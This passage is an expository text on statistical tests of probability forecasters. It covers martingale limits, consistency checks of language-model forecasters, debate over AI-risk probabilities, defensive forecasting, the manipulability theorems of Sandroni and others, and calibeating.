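The martingale property also limits how often a forecast should approach certainty and then prove wrong. For a forecast that starts at 0.5, the limit on how often it should reach 0.9 and then prove wrong takes three steps to derive.

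1. Stop watching when the forecast first reaches 0.9, or when the question resolves if that comes first. The expected value of the forecast at that moment is still 0.5. It is at least 0.9 if it got there and at least zero otherwise, so the probability of reaching 0.9 is at most 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556.
2. Once the forecast is at 0.9 or higher, the event has at most a 0.1 chance of failing.
3. The probability that both things happen is therefore at most 0.556 × 0.1, or about 0.056.

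For a forecast that starts at p₀ and reaches x, the limit is p₀(1 − x)/x.

| Forecast reaches at least this level, then the event fails | Largest probability, starting at 50% | Largest probability, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

*Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) looks only at events that did not happen. If the forecast for such an event started at 50%, it should have reached 90% along the way in at most one in nine cases. In a game between two teams, either could reach 90% and then lose, so the eventual loser should reach 90% in at most about 11% of games, provided neither team starts above that level. If the forecast moves without jumps, these limits are the exact rates.

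One study tested ESPN's live win probabilities for regular-season NFL and NBA games from 2018 to 2024. For each game, it calculated how surprising the losing team's highest win probability was, given the forecast at the start. In 1,832 NFL games, 8.6% of the peaks were surprising at the 10% level and 4.6% at the 5% level, which is about what good forecasts would produce. In 8,261 NBA games, the figures were 13.1% and 7.0%, and a test of the whole distribution gave a p-value below 0.0001.

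The basketball forecasts therefore put the chance of winning close to 100% too often for teams that went on to lose. The model may change its forecasts too much after events in the game, though rounding and delays in the published figures could also contribute. Jumps in the forecasts can't explain the excess, because they make such high forecasts for losing teams rarer than the limits allow.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, extend the idea to forecasts of a quantity, such as the final cost of a reactor, where each forecast is a probability distribution. The tester draws a random value from the new forecast and records its percentile in the old one. If the revisions are coherent, these percentiles are evenly spread and independent.

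Their three examples use invented forecasters. The first moves its central estimate only halfway from the previous one to the best current one. The second gets the central estimate right every time but thinks future shocks are twice as large as they are. An older test that checks only the central estimates does not detect this second fault, but it shows up in the percentiles, which bunch in the middle. In the third example, each forecast is consistent with the next, but the first is inconsistent with the third, so a tester should also compare forecasts that are further apart.

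Wilkinson and Ferro see the method mainly as a check on internal consistency. Attaching a coherent series of forecasts to an unrelated event would change only the final comparison with the outcome.

### Consistency between related answers

A tester can ask a language model many related questions on the same day and check whether the answers are consistent, without waiting for the questions to resolve. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten such checks. It measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

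Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning a presidential election, and one of them is certain to win. The trader bets as if each had a 50% chance. In the measure, a bet earns the logarithm of the factor by which Skeptic's stake would grow. Whichever party wins, the trader earns

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041.

For an event forecast at p and its opposite forecast at q, the largest guaranteed profit is

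−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 50% and 60%, which add up to 110% instead of 100%, give about that much. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, so they are also off by ten points, but they give a profit of about 0.057 because an error of the same size counts for more near 0% or 100%.

"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, on 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions based on news articles. On the Metaculus and Manifold questions, o1-mini failed 58% of the checks that compared its probability for an event with its probability that the event would not happen.

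One check is closely related to the martingale test. A forecast for A should equal the average of the forecasts for A with and without some piece of news B, weighted by how likely B is:

P(A) = P(A | B)P(B) + P(A | not B)(1 − P(B)).

This check tests how a model expects to revise its forecast, but not how it actually revises it when the news arrives. The model o1-mini failed the check 47% of the time on questions from forecasting sites and 45% of the time on news questions.

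Paleka and colleagues also compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means the more inconsistent models tended to be less accurate.

| Check (profit measure) | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
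| Average over possible news | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well, but some other checks barely predicted it. Part of the relationship may exist because generally better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores on the same two sets of questions, at 0.55 and 0.38.

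In one experiment, researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove inconsistencies on particular checks. The forecasts usually became more consistent on those checks, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. An adviser can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

Coherent forecasts may still be inaccurate. An adviser could give each of a series of possible wars a 5% chance, keep its related answers consistent with that figure, and pass every check even if half the wars broke out. Consistency checks can catch some bad advisers early, but only outcomes can show that the forecasts are accurate.

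### Claims that may never be scored

For some claims no useful outcome may ever arrive. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that scenarios for an AI catastrophe have become increasingly sophisticated, but that there are few methods for assigning probabilities to them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on the existing numbers. Their argument has six premises:

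1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways: from the frequency of similar events, from a reliable theory, or from a good record of personal judgment.
3. No past events are similar enough. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
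4. No theory fills the gap. Physics lets scientists estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones, but nothing comparable exists for technology and politics.
5. Personal judgments vary enormously and have little evidence behind them. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters.
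6. Past records can't settle whom to trust. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, scores barely register overestimates of rare events, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction after it happens.

Betting tests weaken one part of the sixth premise. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster F who always gives the true probability and a forecaster G who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that showing F is better would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, and they conclude that G's fault is "simply empirically undetectable".

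But in that calculation, F and G answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out. A Skeptic who uses F's probabilities to bet against G's 1% forecasts gains an average of about 0.0025 in log capital per forecast, and needs about 1,200 such forecasts to reach a capital of 20. If the true probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, as in the thought experiment, that takes about 120,000 questions instead of 100 million. Larger errors are easier to find. If an adviser gives 1% to events that almost never happen, a Skeptic who bets against all of them reaches 20 after about 300 of them fail to happen.

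The rest of the premise still holds. Those 300 events would have to resolve, and success or failure in forecasting them might reveal little about AI. The catastrophe forecast is almost untestable. If an adviser gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, Skeptic's capital grows by only about 1% at most. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to collect on the bet. Betting tests can't settle the other five premises, which concern what governments owe their citizens and what evidence exists.

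Defenders of these forecasts reply that policymakers will judge the risk anyway, and that a word like "negligible" can mean very different things to different readers. Nuclear escalation also lacks a good reference class, yet governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Defenders also value the way forecasts change with new evidence, and argue that nearer-term questions about AI can show who understands the technology better.

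This is a good case for stating beliefs as numbers, but it doesn't justify acting on 3% instead of 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting nearer-term AI milestones. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that claim needs justification as much as the forecasts they criticize.

Stating the numbers also exposes contradictions. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance and a major AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and says that such an attack would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The chance of both an attack and a catastrophe is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total for catastrophe.

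A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would reach an estimate that depends on which model it favored at the start. For example, one model of AI development might imply a 50% chance of catastrophe and another 1%. Someone who gives the first model 80% of their belief arrives at an overall chance of about 40%, while someone who gives it 20% arrives at about 11%. If both models predicted everything that has happened so far equally well, the evidence gives neither person a reason to change their estimate.

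New evidence may not lead two people with different models to agree, since they can interpret it differently. If an AI system finds many serious security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, and the other that the warning will lead to regulation in time. The essay also argues that the event itself can be hard to define. No finite period of history can confirm a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential, because recovery might always come later, so people who define the loss differently are forecasting different events.

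A critic could answer that the models rest on broader claims about algorithms, economics and politics, which ordinary evidence can test. The essay assumes that the rival models fit the past equally well, but doesn't show that real ones do. Betting can check this. If Skeptic uses one model's forecasts to bet against the other's and the capital stays near 1 over many questions, the essay's diagnosis looks right for those two models.

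The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on events that would come before a catastrophe, and on which way each event should move their estimates. Suppose the more pessimistic model gives such an event a 60% chance by 2030 and the other gives it 20%. If the event happens, someone who had put 20% credence in the pessimistic model and 80% in the other should raise the 20% to about 43%. This tests the models' forecasts of the warning signs but not of whether catastrophe would follow, which a model could get wrong even if it was right about every sign.

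## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass

A forecaster who issues the right probabilities will rarely fail a good test. This helps a ministry only if an uninformed forecaster, one who knows no more than the tester about how outcomes arise, is likely to fail the same test. Uninformed forecasters can often pass, because a forecaster who knows how Skeptic will bet can choose forecasts to suit the test without learning anything about the events.

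### Putnam's argument

At first sight, Forecaster seems bound to lose. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) adds a third player, Reality, who chooses each outcome after hearing the forecast. The paper describes a pair of strategies that defeats any forecaster, and traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

- If the forecast p is below 50%, Skeptic buys K/(1 − p) tickets, where K is Skeptic's capital, and Reality makes the event happen. Skeptic gains K.
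- If the forecast is 50% or higher, Skeptic sells K/p tickets, and Reality prevents the event. Skeptic again gains K.

Skeptic's capital doubles every round, so 1 unit becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. Skeptic also cannot go into debt, because a wrong outcome could cost at most K.

This works only if Reality cooperates closely with Skeptic. Reality could just as easily protect Forecaster, by preventing every event that Skeptic bets on and causing every event that Skeptic bets against. Real events, such as ceasefires, don't normally respond to a forecast by turning out the opposite way. Even if Reality is hostile, the argument has another weakness, because Skeptic makes opposite bets on forecasts that differ too little to matter to anyone who uses them. At a forecast of 49.9%, Skeptic buys about two tickets for each unit of capital, and at 50% Skeptic sells two. Because the stake jumps from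 buying to selling, there is no forecast at which Skeptic would rather not bet.

### Defensive forecasting

Now suppose that Skeptic moves first in each round, with the betting game otherwise unchanged. Skeptic announces a function S(p), the number of tickets Skeptic will buy if the forecast is p. This function is continuous, so the stake changes gradually with the forecast. Forecaster sees the function and then announces p. After the outcome y arrives, Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p).

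Forecaster can always choose a p that prevents Skeptic from making a profit. There are three cases.

- **S(p) is zero for some p.** Forecaster announces that p. Skeptic makes no bet, and the capital stays the same.
- **S(p) is positive for every p.** Forecaster announces 1. The capital changes by S(1)(y − 1), which is zero if the event happens and a loss if it doesn't.
- **S(p) is negative for every p.** Forecaster announces 0. The capital changes by S(0)y, which is a loss if the event happens and zero if it doesn't.

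No other case is possible, because a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between. Skeptic's capital therefore never rises above its starting value. The proof assumes nothing about the outcomes, and it holds even if Reality hears the forecast before choosing.

Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer introduced this way of choosing forecasts, called defensive forecasting, in 2005. In their tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), Perdomo and Recht show that it takes little computing. The program first checks whether a forecast of 1 or 0 will work. If neither will, it finds a zero of S by repeatedly halving the interval in which the zero must lie.

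Two rounds show how strange the resulting forecasts can be. Suppose Skeptic starts with 1 unit and uses the stake

S(p) = 0.6 − p + 2E,

where E is the sum of the past errors, outcome minus forecast. Skeptic starts out thinking that 60% is a fair price, and buys more tickets if earlier forecasts were too low.

The first question is whether a ceasefire will last. There are no past errors, so Skeptic's stake against a forecast of p is 0.6 − p, which is zero at p = 0.6. Forecaster says 60%, so Skeptic doesn't bet. The ceasefire lasts, so the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

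The second question is whether a reactor will start up late. The stake is now 0.6 − p + 0.8, or 1.4 − p, which is positive for every forecast. Forecaster therefore says 100%, and Skeptic buys 0.4 tickets at a price of 1 each. If the reactor is late, Skeptic gets the money back and still has 1 unit, but if it starts on time, Skeptic has 0.6.

Forecaster has just given a reactor delay a probability of 100% because a ceasefire held. The forecast is absurd, but this Skeptic can't profit from it. A different Skeptic could, because a bet against a 100% forecast costs nothing and pays out if the reactor starts on time.

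Forecaster can also withstand several betting strategies at once, if they are all known and continuous, by treating them as a single Skeptic who divides the starting capital of 1 unit among them. Their combined capital then never exceeds 1. If ten strategies start with 0.1 each, none can hold more than 1 unit, which is ten times its starting money. A ministry that rejects an adviser when any of the ten reaches a factor of 20 will therefore never reject an adviser who forecasts this way. With 1,000 strategies, one could reach a factor of 1,000, but Shafer's reporting rule requires the tester to count the total capital, which still wouldn't have grown.

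When Skeptic's stakes jump as the forecast changes, as in Putnam's argument, Vovk and Shafer let Forecaster choose at random and hide the choice from Reality until the outcome is settled. Against Putnam's Skeptic, Forecaster could toss a coin and announce either 49.9% or 50.1%. Whatever Reality does, Skeptic is then equally likely to double the capital or lose nearly all of it. The average gain is about 0.2% of the capital per round instead of 100%, and Forecaster can reduce it further by moving the two forecasts closer together.

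### Calibration without knowledge

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved the first result of this kind in a 1998 article. They showed that a randomized forecasting rule can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recounts that several journals rejected the article without review, saying the result "cannot be true", and that it appeared seven years after the technical report.

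Forecaster has to randomize. If Forecaster follows a fixed rule, Reality can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It then rains every day the forecast is 30%, for example, and never when it is 80%.

Hart's own proof, from 1995, gives the simplest intuition. Suppose a "rainmaker" decides each day whether it rains, perhaps by rolling dice. If Forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan, calibration would only require announcing the plan's probability of rain, rounded to the nearest 10%. On days with a forecast of 70%, the real chance would be between 65% and 75%. Over enough of those days, luck would add an error of at most five points, so it would rain on 60% to 80% of them.

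Forecaster doesn't know the opponent's plan, but doesn't need to, because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem covers games in which both players have finitely many strategies and can choose among them at random. If one player has a good reply to every plan the opponent might adopt, that player also has a single randomized plan that is good against all of them. Hart points out that this kind of reasoning is usually a mistake. Every child has a mother, for example, but nobody is the mother of every child. The reasoning is valid here because the game is finite and the players can randomize.

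Hart also shows that a forecaster who knows nothing needs at most N³ forecasts to bring the average calibration error down to 1/N, so ten percentage points takes at most 1,000 forecasts and five points at most 8,000. With a ministry's 50 questions, the forecaster is only guaranteed an error within about 33 points. But using a short record doesn't solve the tester's problem, because much of that margin allows for luck, which also affects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. So a tester with 50 questions can't demand much better calibration from anyone.

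Checking parts of the record separately doesn't stop the uninformed forecaster either. Foster and Vohra describe a 2003 extension by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that covers any list of rules that use past outcomes and current forecasts to select questions. The list can include every such rule that a computer could follow. A randomized forecaster can be calibrated on all of those selections in the long run. Foster and Vohra stress that the past forecasts will match the past outcomes at some distant date, but that this doesn't mean the forecaster has learned what will happen next.

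Weaker tests are much easier to fool. Suppose a tester checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of events that happened. Perdomo and Recht show that a forecaster can pass by saying 100% if the previous event happened and 0% if it didn't. Each forecast then repeats the previous outcome, so the sum of the forecasts never differs by more than one from the number of events that happened.

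Another of their examples doesn't use the outcomes. Suppose a ministry asks for cost ceilings that its reactors should stay under 90% of the time. The adviser can name an impossibly high cost for nine reactors and zero for the tenth. Then 90% of the reactors will stay under their ceilings, even though none of the ceilings is useful.

### Every finite test

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that replacing calibration with another finite test of the record doesn't solve the problem. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass the test, a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass it with high probability.

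A finite test takes n forecasts and their outcomes and returns a pass or a fail. It passes the truth with probability 1 − ε if a forecaster who announces the correct probabilities passes with at least that probability, whatever process produces the outcomes. The tester wants ε, the maximum rate of false alarms, to be small.

A test is manipulable if an uninformed forecaster can be nearly sure of passing it. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, define this exactly. A test is manipulable with probability 1 − ε if there is some random method of producing forecasts such that, for every sequence of outcomes x,

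Pr(the forecasts pass when the outcomes are x) ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability here comes only from the forecaster's own randomizing. The outcomes can be anything.

Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) prove a version of Sandroni's theorem in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*: if a finite test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, then it is manipulable with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, for any δ above zero. For example, suppose a ministry rejects an adviser if Skeptic's capital reaches 20 within 50 questions. By Ville's inequality, an adviser with the right probabilities passes at least 95% of the time. The theorem implies that an uninformed adviser can also pass almost 95% of the time, whatever happens.

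A test with a 5% false-alarm rate can reject a single forecast only if the outcome had at most a 5% chance under that forecast, so an adviser who knows nothing can always pass by saying 50%.

A cruder test shows how randomizing helps. Suppose the tester fails anyone who gives less than 50% to an event that happens, or 50% or more to one that doesn't. A forecaster who knows the right probability passes at least half the time. Any fixed forecast is certain to fail under one of the two outcomes. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 60% passes half the time whether or not the event happens, which is the same minimum the test guarantees to someone who knows the right probability.

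The general proof also uses the minimax idea. The test becomes a game in which Forecaster tries to pass and Nature tries to make Forecaster fail. If Nature had to reveal its plan first, Forecaster could announce the probabilities in that plan and would pass with probability 1 − ε, because the tester has promised that true probabilities will pass that often. This holds even if Nature chooses among several plans at random, since Forecaster can announce the probabilities that result from the lottery. So Forecaster has a good reply to every plan, and Ky Fan's version of the minimax theorem turns these replies into one randomized strategy that works against all of them.

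The test can be manipulated because the tester promises to pass anyone who forecasts the true probabilities. A tester who knows nothing about the process has to accept correct forecasts of any process, which makes it possible for an uninformed forecaster to pass too.

Knowing something about the process may not help the tester. Sandroni and Shmaya consider a tester who knows that the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Even when the true probabilities and the forecasts must both satisfy this restriction, a forecaster who knows nothing can still pass any finite test.

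Eran Shmaya extended the result in 2008 to tests that can wait forever before giving a verdict. The minimax argument breaks down here, because the verdict may depend on the whole infinite record and no finite part of it need settle the matter. Shmaya instead treated forecasting as a game that the players take one move at a time, and used a theorem about such games that Donald Martin had published in 1998. The conclusion is the same as before, as long as the test obeys the prequential principle, so that it uses only the issued forecasts and the outcomes. Some tests that break the principle are not manipulable. (Mathematicians can also construct exceptions that obey it, but these rely on the axiom of choice and are too irregular to count as tests under the usual definition.)

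Both theorems show that a successful strategy exists but give no practical way to find it, so an adviser may be unable to fool an arbitrary test. This is less reassuring for continuous betting tests, because defensive forecasting gives the strategy explicitly and a computer can run it quickly.

### Good news for users, bad news for testers

Olszewski and Sandroni point out two implications of these results. A forecaster who wants to be calibrated can be, no matter how events unfold. But if the forecaster knows which test the tester will use, and that test is manipulable, the tester learns nothing from it about whether the forecaster has any special information, because the tester could have predicted a pass before collecting any data.

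Perdomo and Recht argue for the first reading. They describe defensive forecasting as bookkeeping, in which the forecaster keeps a summary of past errors and chooses each new forecast so that the next error can't reinforce the old ones. If the forecasts pass enough tests of this kind, people can use them as if the outcomes had been drawn at random with those probabilities, even if nothing about the outcomes was random.

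One of their guarantees is useful even for a short record. Suppose a ministry has forecasts from N advisers on each of T questions. A defensive forecaster can combine them so that its average Brier score exceeds that of the best adviser by at most

ln N/(2T).

With ten advisers and 50 questions, the limit is about 0.023. The ministry doesn't need to know in advance which adviser is best, and the guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes. It would also hold if the advisers could revise their forecasts after seeing the combined one.

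But the combined forecast is only guaranteed to be about as good as the best of the ten, so if all ten are poor, it may be poor too. Perdomo and Recht repeatedly say that their own methods are only as good as the baseline they compete with. Nobody can guarantee beforehand that the baseline will be good, because no algorithm can guarantee that the future will resemble the past.

For the second reading, Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a tester who offers a contract, hoping that only informed forecasters will accept it. The forecaster earns a reward for providing forecasts and pays a larger penalty if they fail the test. Suppose the reward is 10, the penalty is 100 and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate. An informed forecaster is guaranteed an average profit of at least 10 − 5 = 5, and an uninformed one who manipulates the test is guaranteed almost the same. If the tester raises the penalty to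 300, neither forecaster is guaranteed an average profit.

The two readings are compatible because they apply to different needs. A hospital that forecasts thousands of readmissions may be satisfied with self-correcting probabilities, wherever they come from. A ministry that asks about a ceasefire usually hopes the adviser knows something about the war, and passing a calibration test isn't evidence of that. Olszewski and Sandroni also warn that forecasts made to pass a test can stay far from the true probabilities and may lack other properties of good forecasts that the test didn't check.

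### A probability for every event

Defensive forecasting also bears on whether a single event has a probability. In *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, Shafer concludes that the crucial question is whether people can agree on a repetitive structure (a series of questions and the data for answering them), rather than whether there is a valid objective model. Once someone has placed the ceasefire in such a series, defensive forecasting can produce a valid probability for it.

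In this sense, every event in an agreed sequence has a probability, including the ceasefire, the reactor delay and the election. But no outcome could refute this claim, because the forecasts will pass the chosen tests however the events turn out. We therefore learn nothing about ceasefires from their success. Physicists who use quantum mechanics, by contrast, state their probabilities without adjusting them after each result, and the results could have counted against those probabilities.

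The choice of sequence also brings back the reference class problem. Suppose 30% of recent ceasefires lasted, but 80% of those brokered by one mediator did. A defensive forecaster working through a list of all recent ceasefires might give the next one about a 30% chance of lasting. Another, working through only that mediator's ceasefires, might give the same one about 80%. Both can pass every test their testers set, and neither record shows which list the ministry should have used.

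The ministry could require one forecaster to match the frequencies in both lists. This is possible, but it leaves the same gap as the case of Alfred, the only Canadian scout at the rodeo. If the mediator brokered only this ceasefire, the totals for the two lists hardly restrict the forecast for it. The people who ask the questions have to agree on a sequence themselves, and they may have good reasons to disagree.

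### The adviser who always gives the base rate

Calibration is easy to fake partly because it doesn't measure how well a forecaster distinguishes one case from another. Suppose 30 of 100 ceasefires last. One adviser gives each of them the base rate, 30%. A second gives 10% to 60 of them, of which six last, and 60% to the other 40, of which 24 last. Both advisers are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell strong ceasefires from weak ones. A third adviser sorts the ceasefires into the same two groups but gives them 30% and 90%, so it distinguishes them as well as the second but is poorly calibrated.

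In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) separate these skills by splitting the Brier score into two parts. One part measures miscalibration, and the other, which they call the refinement score, measures how mixed the outcomes are among events with the same forecast. A lower refinement score is better.

| Adviser | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
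| Base rate | 30% for all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sharp and calibrated | 10% for 60, 60% for 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sharp but miscalibrated | 30% for 60, 90% for 40 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

A calibration test would rank the base-rate adviser above the third one, although the third knows much more about ceasefires. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score, not by calibration alone. In this example, the Brier score is an improvement, but it only gives the two advisers equal scores. The refinement score reveals the third adviser's knowledge, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) likewise treats it as the measure of a forecaster's "expertise".

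The Brier score doesn't provide a pass mark either, because it also depends on how predictable the events were. Foster and Vohra therefore recommend scoring rules for comparing two forecasters, not for checking one forecaster against an unknown truth.

The third adviser's miscalibration is easy to correct afterwards by changing every 30% to 10% and every 90% to 60%. This keeps the sorting and lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.15. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can achieve nearly the same improvement as the questions arrive, by replacing each forecast with the share of earlier events that happened when the adviser gave that same forecast. If the adviser says 90%, and six of the ten earlier events with that forecast happened, the corrected forecast is 60%.

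They call this "calibeating", because the new forecasts beat the old ones by the amount of the old calibration error. More exactly, if the adviser uses m different forecasts on t questions, the new Brier score is at most

old refinement score + (m/t)(ln(t/m) + 1).

The last term shrinks toward zero as the record grows, whatever the outcomes. For the third adviser, with two forecasts and 100 questions, it is about 0.098, so the guaranteed limit is about 0.25, worse than the original score of 0.21. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, the limit falls to about 0.164. The worst case is unlikely, though. If the outcomes within each group arrive in random order and the rule starts each group at 50%, the expected score after 100 questions is about 0.17. A ministry could therefore reasonably try the correction on a record of that length.

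The rule doesn't depend on the numbers the adviser attaches to the groups. Foster and Hart note that a forecast could simply be "a red day". A ministry could apply the same correction to an adviser who says only "likely" or "unlikely", and take the probabilities from the record.

The tester needs to limit the number of distinct forecast values. If an adviser says 71.3% once, 71.4% once and so on, every group contains a single event, and the refinement score is a perfect zero. Rounding the forecasts to a few levels beforehand prevents this.

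The simple rule's forecasts may be miscalibrated, so Foster and Hart also give a randomized version that is calibrated and keeps the adviser's sorting. Their paper extends the method to the logarithmic score and to several forecasters at once, and *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) summarizes these results and related work. All of these methods rely on someone else's sorting. The base-rate adviser puts every ceasefire in one group, so the rule returns the running share of ceasefires that have lasted, and the Brier score stays close to 0.21.

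## Ways to tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed one

The theorems showing that an uninformed forecaster can pass a test depend on several assumptions. The tester uses only the record and promises to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, whatever process produces the outcomes. The forecaster faces the test alone, knows it in advance and has unlimited computing power. Economists and computer scientists have tried dropping each assumption. Dropping any one helps the tester in some way, but many of the resulting tests need far more data than a ministry has.

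### Demanding a whole theory

An adviser that gives one forecast at a time never reveals what it would have forecast if events had gone differently. A tester could instead ask for a complete theory, which gives a probability for the next event after every possible history. In *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, Dekel and Feinberg (2005) used this extra information to construct the first test that an informed forecaster passes with probability one and an uninformed forecaster can't manipulate.

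Their test gives each theory its own set of infinite outcome sequences on which it passes. The theory must give this set a probability of 1, so a correct theory passes with probability 1. The set must also be topologically small, or "category one". This means that it can be covered by a countable list of pieces, where some finite run of further outcomes can always rule out a given piece for good, whatever has happened so far. For example, a theory that gives every event an independent 60% chance passes if the share of events that happen tends to 60%. One piece contains the sequences whose share stays between 55% and 65% from the 1,000th event onward, and a long enough run of events that don't happen will always take the share below 55%.

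A forecaster might still pass by picking a theory at random. To prevent this, Dekel and Feinberg's test fails every theory on an uncountable collection of sequences, except on any sequence to which the theory gives a positive probability. A random method can give positive probability to only countably many sequences, so it is certain to fail on the rest. However, their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni illustrate the problem with a forecaster who always says 50% for an event that happens every time except every third time. No researcher can work out whether this forecaster passes Dekel and Feinberg's test.

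Olszewski and Sandroni's own test, the global category test, has explicit rules and doesn't need the continuum hypothesis. It has three steps:

1. The tester writes an endless list of outcome sequences s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, which includes a continuation of every finite record. The list could contain every sequence in which only finitely many events happen.
2. In each round k, the tester sets a trap around every listed sequence. The trap around sᵢ contains all the other sequences that begin the same way as sᵢ, up to some point. The tester picks the earliest point at which the forecaster's theory gives the trap a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ⁺ⁱ.
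3. The tester rejects the theory if the actual sequence is not on the list and falls into at least one trap in every round.

Under the theory, the traps in round k have a total probability of at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1/2ᵏ⁺² + … = 1/2ᵏ. This bound shrinks toward zero as k grows, so the probability that a correct theory falls into a trap in every round is zero.

Choosing a theory at random doesn't help the forecaster, because every theory has traps around the same listed sequences, and the traps differ only in size. Around each listed sequence, a narrower trap fits inside the traps of nearly all the theories the forecaster might pick. Some outcome sequences fall into these narrower traps round after round, and the forecaster is certain to fail on them.

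The test needs infinite data because no finite record can settle all of its infinitely many rounds. Olszewski and Sandroni also give a version that can reject a theory in finite time, with a small rate of false alarms, but it can never pass one in finite time. They prove that any test that rarely rejects the truth and reaches every pass in finite time can be manipulated, even when the tester has the whole theory. A test with a deadline must reach every pass in finite time, so demanding a theory does not protect a ministry that must decide after 50 questions against manipulation.

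The test may also miss obvious errors. Suppose the tester lists the sequences in the order 0000…, 1000…, 0100…, 1100…, like binary numbers written backwards. A theory that always forecasts 50% then fails only if the record keeps producing runs of non-events far longer than the whole record before them. After a ten-question record that ends with an event, such a run would have to last more than 500 questions. If the event happens two times out of three in a regular pattern, the 50% theory passes, although any calibration test would reject it. Olszewski and Sandroni suggest combining the global category test with other tests, and adding it can't make those tests more likely to reject a correct theory. They don't claim it is likely to catch an uninformed forecaster, and they stop short of recommending it.

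Another difficulty is that these tests must rely on forecasts nobody has been able to check. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) considers tests that reject a theory using only the outcomes so far and the theory's forecasts up to that date. Any such test that rarely rejects the truth can be manipulated, however much data the tester has. A test that avoids manipulation may therefore have to reject a theory today because of a forecast like "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after", before anyone knows whether it will rain tomorrow. An adviser could reasonably object to failing for that reason.

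Dekel and Feinberg acknowledge that they can't test a person who "feels in their bones" what each day's weather will be, because that person has no theory to hand over. But a tester can run an AI model with fixed weights and settings on invented histories. None of these papers discusses AI models, but it seems to follow that a tester could extract the model's whole theory this way. The vendor would have to keep the model unchanged, and each invented history would need the news reports that the model would have received. The model might also give different forecasts when a history is recognizably invented. The result about deadlines would apply even with perfect access.

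### Knowing something about how the outcomes arise

A tester who knows enough about the process can sometimes catch an uninformed forecaster quickly. Suppose a ministry knows that 50 ceasefires all have the same chance of lasting, independently of each other, and an adviser claims to know that chance. The ministry asks for one number in advance and passes the adviser if the share that lasts is within 14 points of it. An adviser who knows the chance passes at least about 95% of the time. An adviser who knows nothing can choose at random among four well-spaced numbers, which guarantees only a 25% chance of passing.

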